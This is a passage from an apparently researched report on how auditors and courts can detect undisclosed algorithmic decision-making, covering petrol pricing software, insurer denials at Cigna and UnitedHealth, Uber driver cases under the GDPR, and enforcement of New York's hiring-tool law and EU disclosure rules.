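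German law has required stations to report every price change in real time since 2013. The researchers had these prices for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. In a 2023 summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) list the four markers they used:

- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of response to rivals' price changes
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil
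- the response to local weather

Assad, Clark and colleagues chose these measures because sellers of the software promised fast, continuous reactions to market conditions. Their earlier 2021 draft used the average size of price changes in place of oil and weather.

For each marker, a structural-break test asks whether a station's record fits better as two periods than as one. It tries every week as the dividing point and calculates an F-statistic, which is large when the split removes much of the unexplained variation. For a simple change in the average over n weeks:

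F = (variation around one average − variation around two averages) ÷ (variation around two averages ÷ (n − 2))

Variation here means the sum of squared differences from the average. Suppose a station changes its price 5, 7, 5, 7, 9, 11, 9 and 11 times a day in eight successive weeks. The variation around the overall average of 8 is 40. Splitting the record after week 4 gives averages of 6 and 10 and reduces the variation to 8, so F is 32 ÷ (8 ÷ 6), or 24. Splitting after week 2 gives an F of only 2.2. The end of week 4 is therefore the best candidate for a break.

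A break in one marker could have many causes, such as a new manager who likes to change prices often. The researchers classified a station as an adopter only if the best candidate breaks in at least two of the four markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified.

That rule alone would not exclude coincidence, because every record has a week with the highest F, even if nothing changed. If the highest-F weeks for four unrelated markers fell at random in a period of 100 weeks, two or more would fall within the same four weeks at over a third of stations. Break tests therefore also need a minimum F, which has to be higher than usual because they search many weeks. The best evidence that the method found something real is that most of the breaks in the study came in the summer of 2017, just when the software became widely available, whereas random breaks would be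 scattered over the whole period.

### The effect on petrol margins

The researchers then asked whether the software raised margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. A simple comparison could mislead because an ambitious manager might both buy software and raise margins in other ways. They therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology. In the 2021 draft, they also predicted adoption from local broadband, since the software needs a good connection, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

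Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations with local competitors. According to the summary, margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted, and the increase was almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Stations in these markets also began to match a rival's price cuts faster, which makes cutting prices less worthwhile.

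The results changed when different markers were used to identify adopters. The 2021 draft classified about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated a margin increase of 9%. Researchers had no list of known adopters to check which version identified stations more accurately, so they could not calculate a false positive rate as a detector's developer can.

The margin result makes it unlikely that the classification was mostly noise, because randomly chosen stations should not have raised their margins. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the change. A brand that moved pricing from station managers to analysts at headquarters could also produce simultaneous breaks at many stations, followed by higher margins. The test also misses any station that used the software throughout the three years.

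### Conditions in benefits, hiring and sentencing

Regan can run the same chess engines that cheats use, and the petrol researchers had price records from before stations used pricing software. Both had many finely graded choices to study and a human baseline. The table gives a rough judgement of how far decisions about people meet these conditions.

| Condition | Chess | Petrol | Benefits | Hiring | Sentencing |
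|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine available for comparison | Yes | No | Rarely | Sometimes, for commercial tools | Sometimes, for risk scores |
| Record from before the machine | Earlier games | Yes | In agency files | In employer files, if kept | Often in court records |
| Many finely graded choices | Yes | Yes | Many, but often yes or no | Many, but often yes or no | Graded in months, but few per judge |
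| Human baseline for similar cases | Yes | Each station's own past | Possible | Difficult, as each job differs | Possible, but cases vary greatly |

Benefits offices may be the best place to repeat the petrol study, because they decide large numbers of similar claims under the same rules. Criminal sentences are more finely graded than benefits decisions, but a judge who passes 100 a year provides less evidence than a petrol station does in a month. Employers often change what they want from one vacancy to the next, so an auditor may have no comparable human decisions even if the employer kept all its records.

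An auditor who obtained an agency's tool could try Regan's method. Suppose officers working without the tool match its result in 80% of cases, and one officer who may be using it matches its result in 450 of 500. The expected number of matches is 400, with a standard deviation of 8.9, giving a z-score of 5.6, which would exceed FIDE's highest threshold.

But this calculation assumes that every unaided officer agrees with the tool at the same underlying rate. If officers' rates vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the standard deviation of the number of agreements in 500 cases rises to about 27, and z falls to 1.9. Chess ratings account for much of this variation between players, but officials have no equivalent. The auditor would therefore need each officer's decisions from before the tool was introduced.

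High agreement would also mean something different than it does in chess, because chess players are forbidden to consult engines, whereas an agency might tell its officers to look at the tool's recommendation. A high z-score could then show that the tool influenced an officer's choices, but not that the officer had stopped thinking about them. A low score means little unless the auditor has the version of the tool that the officer used.

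### Other causes of a sudden change

An agency's refusal rate can jump suddenly because a new law takes effect, a court rejects the old interpretation or a manager sets a target. New staff may be stricter, and a drive to clear a backlog may mean that many old and difficult cases are decided at once. The applicants may also change if a government closes one benefit and people with weaker claims apply for another. Sometimes only the records change, as when a new database starts to count withdrawn applications as refusals.

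A detailed new guideline could raise an agency's refusal rate, make its officers more consistent and speed up decisions in the same week, so requiring several breaks close together does not rule out a policy change as the cause. An auditor should look for changes that a guideline would not cause, such as outcomes that start to follow a database field the rules do not mention.

Comparing offices can help if they adopt a tool at different times, because a national rule should affect all of them at once, while breaks caused by the tool should follow its rollout. If the agency introduces the tool everywhere on the day a new law takes effect, the auditor will need the agency's internal records to tell their effects apart.

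## Claimed human review at Cigna and Uber

An organisation whose software recommends decisions can answer almost any suspicion by saying that a person reviewed them, as IRCC did in its letter to Kémy Adé. The decision seldom refutes this, because the reviewer sends the same letter whether they studied the file and agreed with the recommendation or approved it unread. The best evidence about the American health insurer Cigna came from its internal records. Uber lost a case in Amsterdam largely because it supplied too little evidence.

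### Signing denials in batches

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. Cigna employs doctors called medical directors for these reviews. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system that Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

PxDx is much simpler than a language model. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and, for each one, the diagnoses that justify paying for it. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list. Cigna can pay automatically if they match; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny fifty claims.

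The list changed outcomes as well as saving time. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. People at Cigna wrote the rule, but if the former employees are right, software applied it to each patient and the doctor only signed.

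Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. The vague wording made him suspect that Cheryl Dopke, the medical director who signed it, had not taken much care. He was right to be suspicious, but he could not have learned from the letter that Dopke had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

### The spreadsheets behind the 1.2 seconds

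That figure came from internal spreadsheets, which listed Cigna's medical directors and, in a column headed "PxDx", the number of cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said the numbers were denials. The directors also received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, enough time for most people to read about five words. The reviews took about 100 hours in total.

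Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the denial counts are damaging even without it. Dopke denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. The three doctors made most of the 300,000 denials, and on the same schedule they could have spent at most about 13 seconds per claim on average.

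### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna first told ProPublica that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It gave a fuller account to a federal court in California, where patients are suing over the system. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

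Cigna's defence has some merit, since a doctor may need only a few seconds to check whether two codes match. But the codes did not include van Terheyden's reasons for having the test, so a longer look at the same screen would not have helped him. A second Cigna doctor looked more closely at his records and rejected his appeal because they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect a deficiency. An independent doctor later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

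The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that an algorithm may not make the decision merely "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors only pushed a button.

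The same order shows how hard it is for patients to identify the system that denied their claims. All six plaintiffs alleged that PxDx had processed their claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that everyone denied through PxDx receives a separate letter listing the services, diagnosis codes and coverage policy, and that Cigna had sent no such letter for three of the six. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, and Drozd found that PxDx had not processed those three plaintiffs' claims.

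A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that did mention PxDx but didn't explain it. Rentsch says he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's article seven years later. Drozd dismissed two of Rentsch's three claims as too late, partly because the letter had given him notice. Even a letter with everything Cigna's medical officer described would not disclose how long the doctor spent on the claim or how many other claims were in the same batch.

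Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all patients in the same position. The trial is scheduled for November 2027, so a judgment on whether the reviews were adequate is probably at least a year away.

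### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program its subsidiary naviHealth uses to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run, publicly funded insurance mainly for older Americans. Patients and their families allege that it stopped paying when the predicted stay ran out, although its plans promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

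The alleged sign of machine authorship is a close match between predicted and actual stays. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the health news site STAT that managers told clinical employees to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so the goal makes sense only as an average over many patients. But an average can match the prediction even if half the patients leave five days early and the other half five days late, so an auditor would need the predicted and actual stay for each patient.

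Even a close match for each patient would be ambiguous because of how UnitedHealth Group says it uses nH Predict. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says the tool helps staff plan a patient's discharge and choose dates for reviewing whether care is still necessary. It says that care coordinators can approve more care but only its physicians can deny it, and that those physicians do not rely on the tool. UnitedHealth gave a similar answer when the patients sued in 2023, according to Healthcare Dive.

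If staff schedule reviews around the predicted discharge date, denials will cluster near that date even if every physician decides independently of the tool. A better test would compare similar patients whom physicians reviewed on the same day of their stay, but whose predicted lengths of stay differed. If the physicians ignore the prediction, they should deny further care about equally often whether the predicted stay was short or long.

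In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients also cite a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019 and brought its own staff and procedures along with the software, so any of these could have caused the rise.

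Denials at rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute hospitals could help separate these causes, because naviHealth manages care there too but says it does not use nH Predict. If denials rose as much in those hospitals as in nursing facilities, the tool was probably not the main reason. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) excludes documents about policies and practices in those hospitals as irrelevant because the tool is not used there, so the patients may have lost their best comparison group.

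The March 2026 order helps the patients in other respects. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement, how its internal AI board oversaw the tool, and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend care. The last category matters because the patients allege that employees who departed from the prediction faced discipline or dismissal. The company need not hand over the source code, data or rules, but an auditor could test for reliance using only the predictions and the physicians' decisions.

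UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents by February. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim* reports that the new order covered tens of thousands more. In September the court moved the deadline for the patients' expert evidence to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on whether physicians made the decisions.

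The lawsuit's much-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate deserves little weight. It is based on how many denials were reversed after a medical professional reviewed them. The Hospitalist notes that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. ProPublica reported that a congressional letter sent to Cigna after its earlier report cited a reversal rate of about 80% for one group of denials. Such a rate is a good reason to investigate an insurer, but it does not measure the error rate of its software.

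### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

European law gives people some rights to find out about such decisions without relying on a leak. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

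Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. If Article 22 covers a decision about them, they are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. An organisation therefore has a strong incentive to say that a person took part in the decision. If that claim is accepted, the restrictions in Article 22 do not apply, and the organisation can argue that it does not have to explain the logic.

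Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested these rights in the Dutch courts from 2020, with the support of a British drivers' union. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers could produce the messages in which Uber accused them in general terms, and could testify that nobody had spoken to them before their accounts were closed. Uber acknowledged that software had flagged the suspected fraud. The drivers had no way to show what happened next inside an Uber office in Kraków.

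Uber said that its specialists investigated each flag and that two of them had to agree before a driver's account was closed. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not when it ruled in April 2023. It noted that Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge, and that the employees had not heard the drivers' side. On that evidence, the court considered the human role little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions.

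Under the usual Dutch rule, whoever makes a claim has to prove it, so the drivers had to give good grounds for thinking that software had made the decisions. Once they had, Uber could not simply deny it, because only Uber knew how its staff worked. The GDPR's accountability principle supports this, since it requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. The court did not rule out that staff in Kraków had looked at the files. If Uber had produced records of what its employees examined and how often they cleared a driver, it might well have won.

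Ola's drivers mostly wanted information. The district court had already found that software alone decided certain deductions from their pay. The appeal court also required Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles, which affected the work drivers received. Uber and Ola both objected, with little success, that explanations would expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. Even after Uber's drivers won, the company did not tell two of them enough about why it had closed their accounts, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000.

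### Later rulings and guidance

The EU's Court of Justice has since made it harder to rely on a nominal human decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency calculated her score. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

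In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company may invoke trade secrets, but it must then show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see.

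Regulators mostly define meaningful review by what the reviewer can do. European guidance from 2018 calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on more detailed guidance, which also covers time pressure and the design of the reviewer's screen. That September, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that human oversight can create false confidence in a system if the overseers cannot really intervene.

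California's privacy regulator adopted a similar definition in 2025, under which a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The test in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Neither sets a minimum time per file or rate of disagreement with the software, so an auditor has to decide which measurements would show that the review was real.

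### Time per file

Logs of when a reviewer opened and closed each file put an upper limit on how much the reviewer can have read. They are most useful when the times are very short, as at Cigna. A long time is weaker evidence of review, because a file may stay open while the reviewer makes a phone call.

Very different working habits can produce the same average. A doctor who examined one claim in a hundred for two minutes and signed the rest unread would also average 1.2 seconds. The auditor therefore needs each file's review time, length and difficulty. A short review may be adequate if an application lacks a required signature, or if the reviewer read the file the day before.

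Timing is also easy to manipulate. A manager can tell staff to keep every file open for at least three minutes, or have the software disable the approval button until then. An auditor might notice an unnatural number of reviews lasting just over three minutes. Logs of scrolling and opened documents are harder to fake, but they still cannot show that the reviewer was paying attention.

### Override rates

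The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. If it is zero over thousands of difficult cases, the reviewers are probably not contributing much. But a low rate could also mean that the software makes few mistakes. The table gives an invented example of two offices that each review 10,000 recommendations and never reject a correct one.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Share caught by reviewers | Overrides | Override rate | Errors that reach people |
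|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 200 | 80% | 160 | 1.6% | 40 |
| Poor software, careless reviewers | 800 | 20% | 160 | 1.6% | 640 |

Both offices have the same override rate, but the second issues sixteen times as many wrong decisions. A high rate can also be misleading, since reviewers may reject correct recommendations out of prejudice or distrust of the software.

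The direction of the overrides also matters. At UnitedHealth, coordinators can extend care on their own but need a physician to deny it. An auditor there should separately count how often physicians approve care beyond the predicted stay and how often they end it early.

An office that expects an audit can set a quota for overrides, which staff can meet by changing trivial details or rejecting recommendations in low-stakes cases. The auditor should therefore read a sample of overrides and check whether each one changed the outcome and whether the stated reason came from the file.

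### Access and authority

Reviewers cannot catch errors in information they never see. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims routed to them for denial lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender. An auditor can quickly check whether reviewers can see what they need by sitting at a reviewer's screen and looking for evidence that would change a decision. System permissions and logs of opened documents would show whether the reviewers could have looked further, and whether they did.

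These checks are better at exposing inadequate review than at proving adequate review. A reviewer may have access to a 200-page file but no time to read it. An organisation can also have its software open every document automatically, so that the log looks thorough.

Staff may also lack real authority to override the software. A manual may allow them to reject any recommendation while managers reprimand those who do so often. Performance targets, disciplinary records and confidential interviews are better evidence of this authority than the manual, so the records that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce may matter more than a description of the software. But discipline after an override can be proper if the employee ignored the evidence.

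### Test files with a known wrong recommendation

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to give them cases with known errors. An auditor takes closed cases in which the right result is clear, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and mixes them into the normal queue. Someone must intercept the results before they affect anyone. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

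Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish a careful reviewer, who catches 80% of errors, from a careless one, who catches 20%. The auditor passes anyone who catches more than half of the test errors. If the files are independent, the chance that a reviewer with catch rate p catches exactly k of n errors is:

probability = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

With seven files, the careful reviewer has a 3.3% chance of failing by catching three or fewer. The careless reviewer has the same chance of passing by catching four or more, because 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%.

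| Test files | Catches needed to pass | Chance that the careful reviewer fails | Chance that the careless reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Seven files are therefore enough to keep both errors below 5%, and thirteen keep them below 1%. In an office with 100 careful reviewers, the seven-file test would wrongly fail about three, so the thirteen-file test is better if anyone's job depends on the result. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 60% would take about 50 files.

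The auditor can also combine this result with the override rate to estimate how often the software is wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of test errors and override 1.6% of ordinary recommendations, the software is wrong in about 2% of cases. If they catch only 20%, it is wrong in about 8%. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and that reviewers rarely reject correct recommendations. The auditor can check the second assumption by including files with correct recommendations. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

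Planting too many errors can make reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Test files should therefore be rare, so auditing each reviewer may take months.

An organisation can defeat the test by warning its staff or by choosing errors too absurd to miss, such as an immunologist who builds robot panels. A regulator should therefore select the files, decide when to insert them, and compare how long reviewers spend on them and on ordinary files. An applicant could submit an unusual case to see how an office handles it, but cannot plant a wrong recommendation in the office's software.

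## Enforcing disclosure under New York's hiring law and EU rules

Some laws require organisations to disclose that they use a machine. This is meant to make detection unnecessary, but the authorities still have to find the organisations that don't disclose it. New York City has enforced such a law against employers since July 2023. The EU requires disclosure from online platforms and, since August 2026, from some publishers of AI-generated text.

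### Which hiring tools the New York law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, classifies, ranks or recommends people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

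The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Two employers might buy the same scoring software. If one weights the score at 40% and the interview and work experience at 30% each, the law applies. If the other weights the score at 30% and the interview and experience at 35% each, it can argue that the law does not apply.

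The machine score may still determine most of the second employer's choices, even though its official weight is the lowest. If candidates' machine scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while interviewers' and recruiters' ratings each have a standard deviation of 5, the machine score accounts for about 85% of the variation in the totals and largely determines the ranking, assuming the three scores are independent.

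The output also has to be a prediction or classification. A language model that summarises résumés without rating them may therefore fall outside the law, although a recruiter could rely on a bad summary as easily as an asylum caseworker could.

Employers decide whether their tools meet these tests and do not have to report the answer to anyone. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software, says many employers escape the law by claiming some human involvement. That claim should not be enough, because the rules cover a score that outweighs every other criterion even if a person makes the final choice, but rejected candidates cannot see how the criteria were weighted.

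### A search of 391 employers' websites

A few months after enforcement of New York's hiring law began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required disclosures as job seekers would. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they spent up to 30 minutes per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

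The 5% figure for published audits may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers drew their sample partly from employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. The study may also have undercounted notices, since the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices that employers emailed.

Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit should have published one, so the researchers do not conclude that all of them broke the law. They call this uncertainty "null compliance." An employer without a published audit may not use a hiring tool at all, may use one that it considers outside the law, or may not know that the law exists. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and decided to keep the results private.

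The table shows how little the 5% reveals. It assumes that 50 of 1,000 employers publish an audit and that all 50 needed to.

| Employers using a covered tool | Silent employers in breach | Share of silent employers in breach | Compliance among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 200 | 150 | 16% | 25% |
| 500 | 450 | 47% | 10% |

All three rows would look identical to someone searching the employers' websites. To tell which row is correct, an auditor would have to find out how many employers use covered tools, which the disclosures were supposed to reveal.

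When the researchers asked the employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 of these said the law did not apply to them. One said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Some of these answers may well be correct, but the law provides no formal way to challenge them.

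The audits that employers do publish may also be unusually favourable. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In a related study, some auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer with poor results to risk a $1,500 fine instead of publishing evidence that people could use to sue for discrimination.

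More audits appeared later, and Metaxa (2025) and several co-authors found 116 that had become public by early November 2024. They describe the search as extremely difficult. They looked for every available audit, so their total cannot be compared directly with the 18 in the earlier sample. It also does not show what share of covered employers had complied.

### What the Comptroller found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring law and relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective".

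New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's information line, and only three reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

But poor call handling is probably only a small part of why there were so few complaints. Even if only a quarter of complaints got through, the two recorded would imply about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. More likely, candidates did not know they had anything to complain about. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says a complaint should include the name and type of the tool. A candidate who received no notice would rarely know these details, and even a proper notice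 need not name the product.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and whether the companies had published what the law requires.

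The difference suggests that DCWP's checks were superficial, although the 17 cases are not proven violations. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to commit to investigating all 17.

Neither review could reveal much about undisclosed tools. DCWP had taken the 32 names from published lists of companies with bias audits, so every company had already disclosed something. If DCWP had inspected 32 randomly chosen employers, and 10% of the city's employers were secretly using covered tools, it would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one of those secret users, but inspectors would have needed access to the employers' records to recognise it.

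*Null Compliance* says the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller considers proactive enforcement allowed. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because nothing in the law's enforcement clause requires a complaint before the city goes to court.

Money and expertise were more obvious limits on enforcement. Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, told the City Council in June 2025 that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

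### New leadership in 2026

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused the two recommendations most likely to uncover employers that disclose nothing: studying why so few people complain, and setting up a process for finding violations without complaints.

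Sam Levine became DCWP commissioner in January 2026 with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases about hidden fees, subscriptions, employment agencies and delivery workers' pay, but none involving a hiring tool. By November DCWP had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's priorities and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. DCWP is therefore much better placed to look for undisclosed tools than it was during the audit, though its larger budget doesn't show that it has found any.

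The basic rule for which tools employers must disclose has not changed. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

Other states have written broader notice duties. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, describe a Connecticut law that will apply from October 2027 to tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. The employer judges, at least initially, whether a tool meets that test. Notices must include the tool's trade name, so a candidate could at least identify the software in a complaint. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees about AI, but it has postponed the detailed rules on how to do so.

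### Declarations of automation by online platforms

The EU has tried a different approach for social media. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Platforms must also send each decision and its reasons to a public European Commission database "without undue delay" (*Automated Transparency*, 2024).

Each record states whether the decision was not automated, partially automated or fully automated, and whether software detected the content. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) used these fields to compare eight large platforms during the database's first two months. Most platforms declared extensive automation, but X, formerly Twitter, declared that it used only people.

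*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that platforms that made more decisions per user generally declared more automation, with a correlation of 0.6. This makes sense, because a platform that moderates millions of posts can hardly have people read them all. But the correlation is weak evidence, because it is based on only eight platforms and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9.

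The researchers also compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports. Seven of the eight reports gave detailed information on automation, and the researchers found many inconsistencies with the database. X was particularly puzzling because it declared no automation but recorded very short delays between a post appearing and X's decision on it.

That combination is suspicious, but it does not prove that X's declarations were false. The delay includes the time a post waits in a queue, so a well-staffed team could act on new complaints within minutes. X might have called a decision manual whenever an employee clicked the final button, even if software had found the post and proposed removing it. It might also have filled in the form carelessly, entering the same date for the post and the decision or leaving the automation field at a default value.

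The sample of decisions may also be unrepresentative. Platforms do not have to give reasons for removing deceptive, high-volume commercial content, where they are likely to use the most automation. If spam filters made most of X's automated decisions, the remaining decisions could have been much more manual than its moderation as a whole.

Staff time would be a better test than delay, as it was for Cigna's medical directors. A platform can make decisions quickly by hiring more people, so a short delay alone doesn't limit how long a person could have spent on each one. If 100 moderators working eight-hour shifts made a million manual decisions a day, they would have less than three seconds for each. An outsider could attempt this calculation because the largest platforms must publish information about their moderation staff.

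These findings cover the database's first months and may not describe X's declarations today, but the basic design has lasted. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) finds that every published statement still declares whether the decision was automated. Platforms must also describe the facts they relied on. But none of the 35 fields gives a reader enough to reconstruct the decision, so outsiders can compare declarations with each other but cannot check them against what happened.

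### Labels for text on public matters

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI systems, contains a separate duty to label some text. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed several of the Act's deadlines, but the labelling duty began on schedule on 2 August.

Under Article 50(4), organisations must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* gives politics, public administration, the justice system and public health as examples. A ministry's web page about new visa rules could need a label, but a refusal letter like Kémy Adé's would not, because the ministry sends it to one person rather than publishing it. Whether court judgments need a label is less clear, since courts publish many of them but write them mainly to decide a dispute.

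Publishers do not need to label AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the Commission's guidelines require the review to be substantive, not cursory. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make a material change after the reviewer has approved the text.

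This exception is sensible because readers mainly need to know whether somebody has checked the text and will answer for its mistakes. However, it is nearly impossible to tell from the text whether the exception applies. The table shows four ways a ministry might produce exactly the same notice.

| How the ministry produced the notice | Label required? |
|---|---|
| An official wrote it without AI | No |
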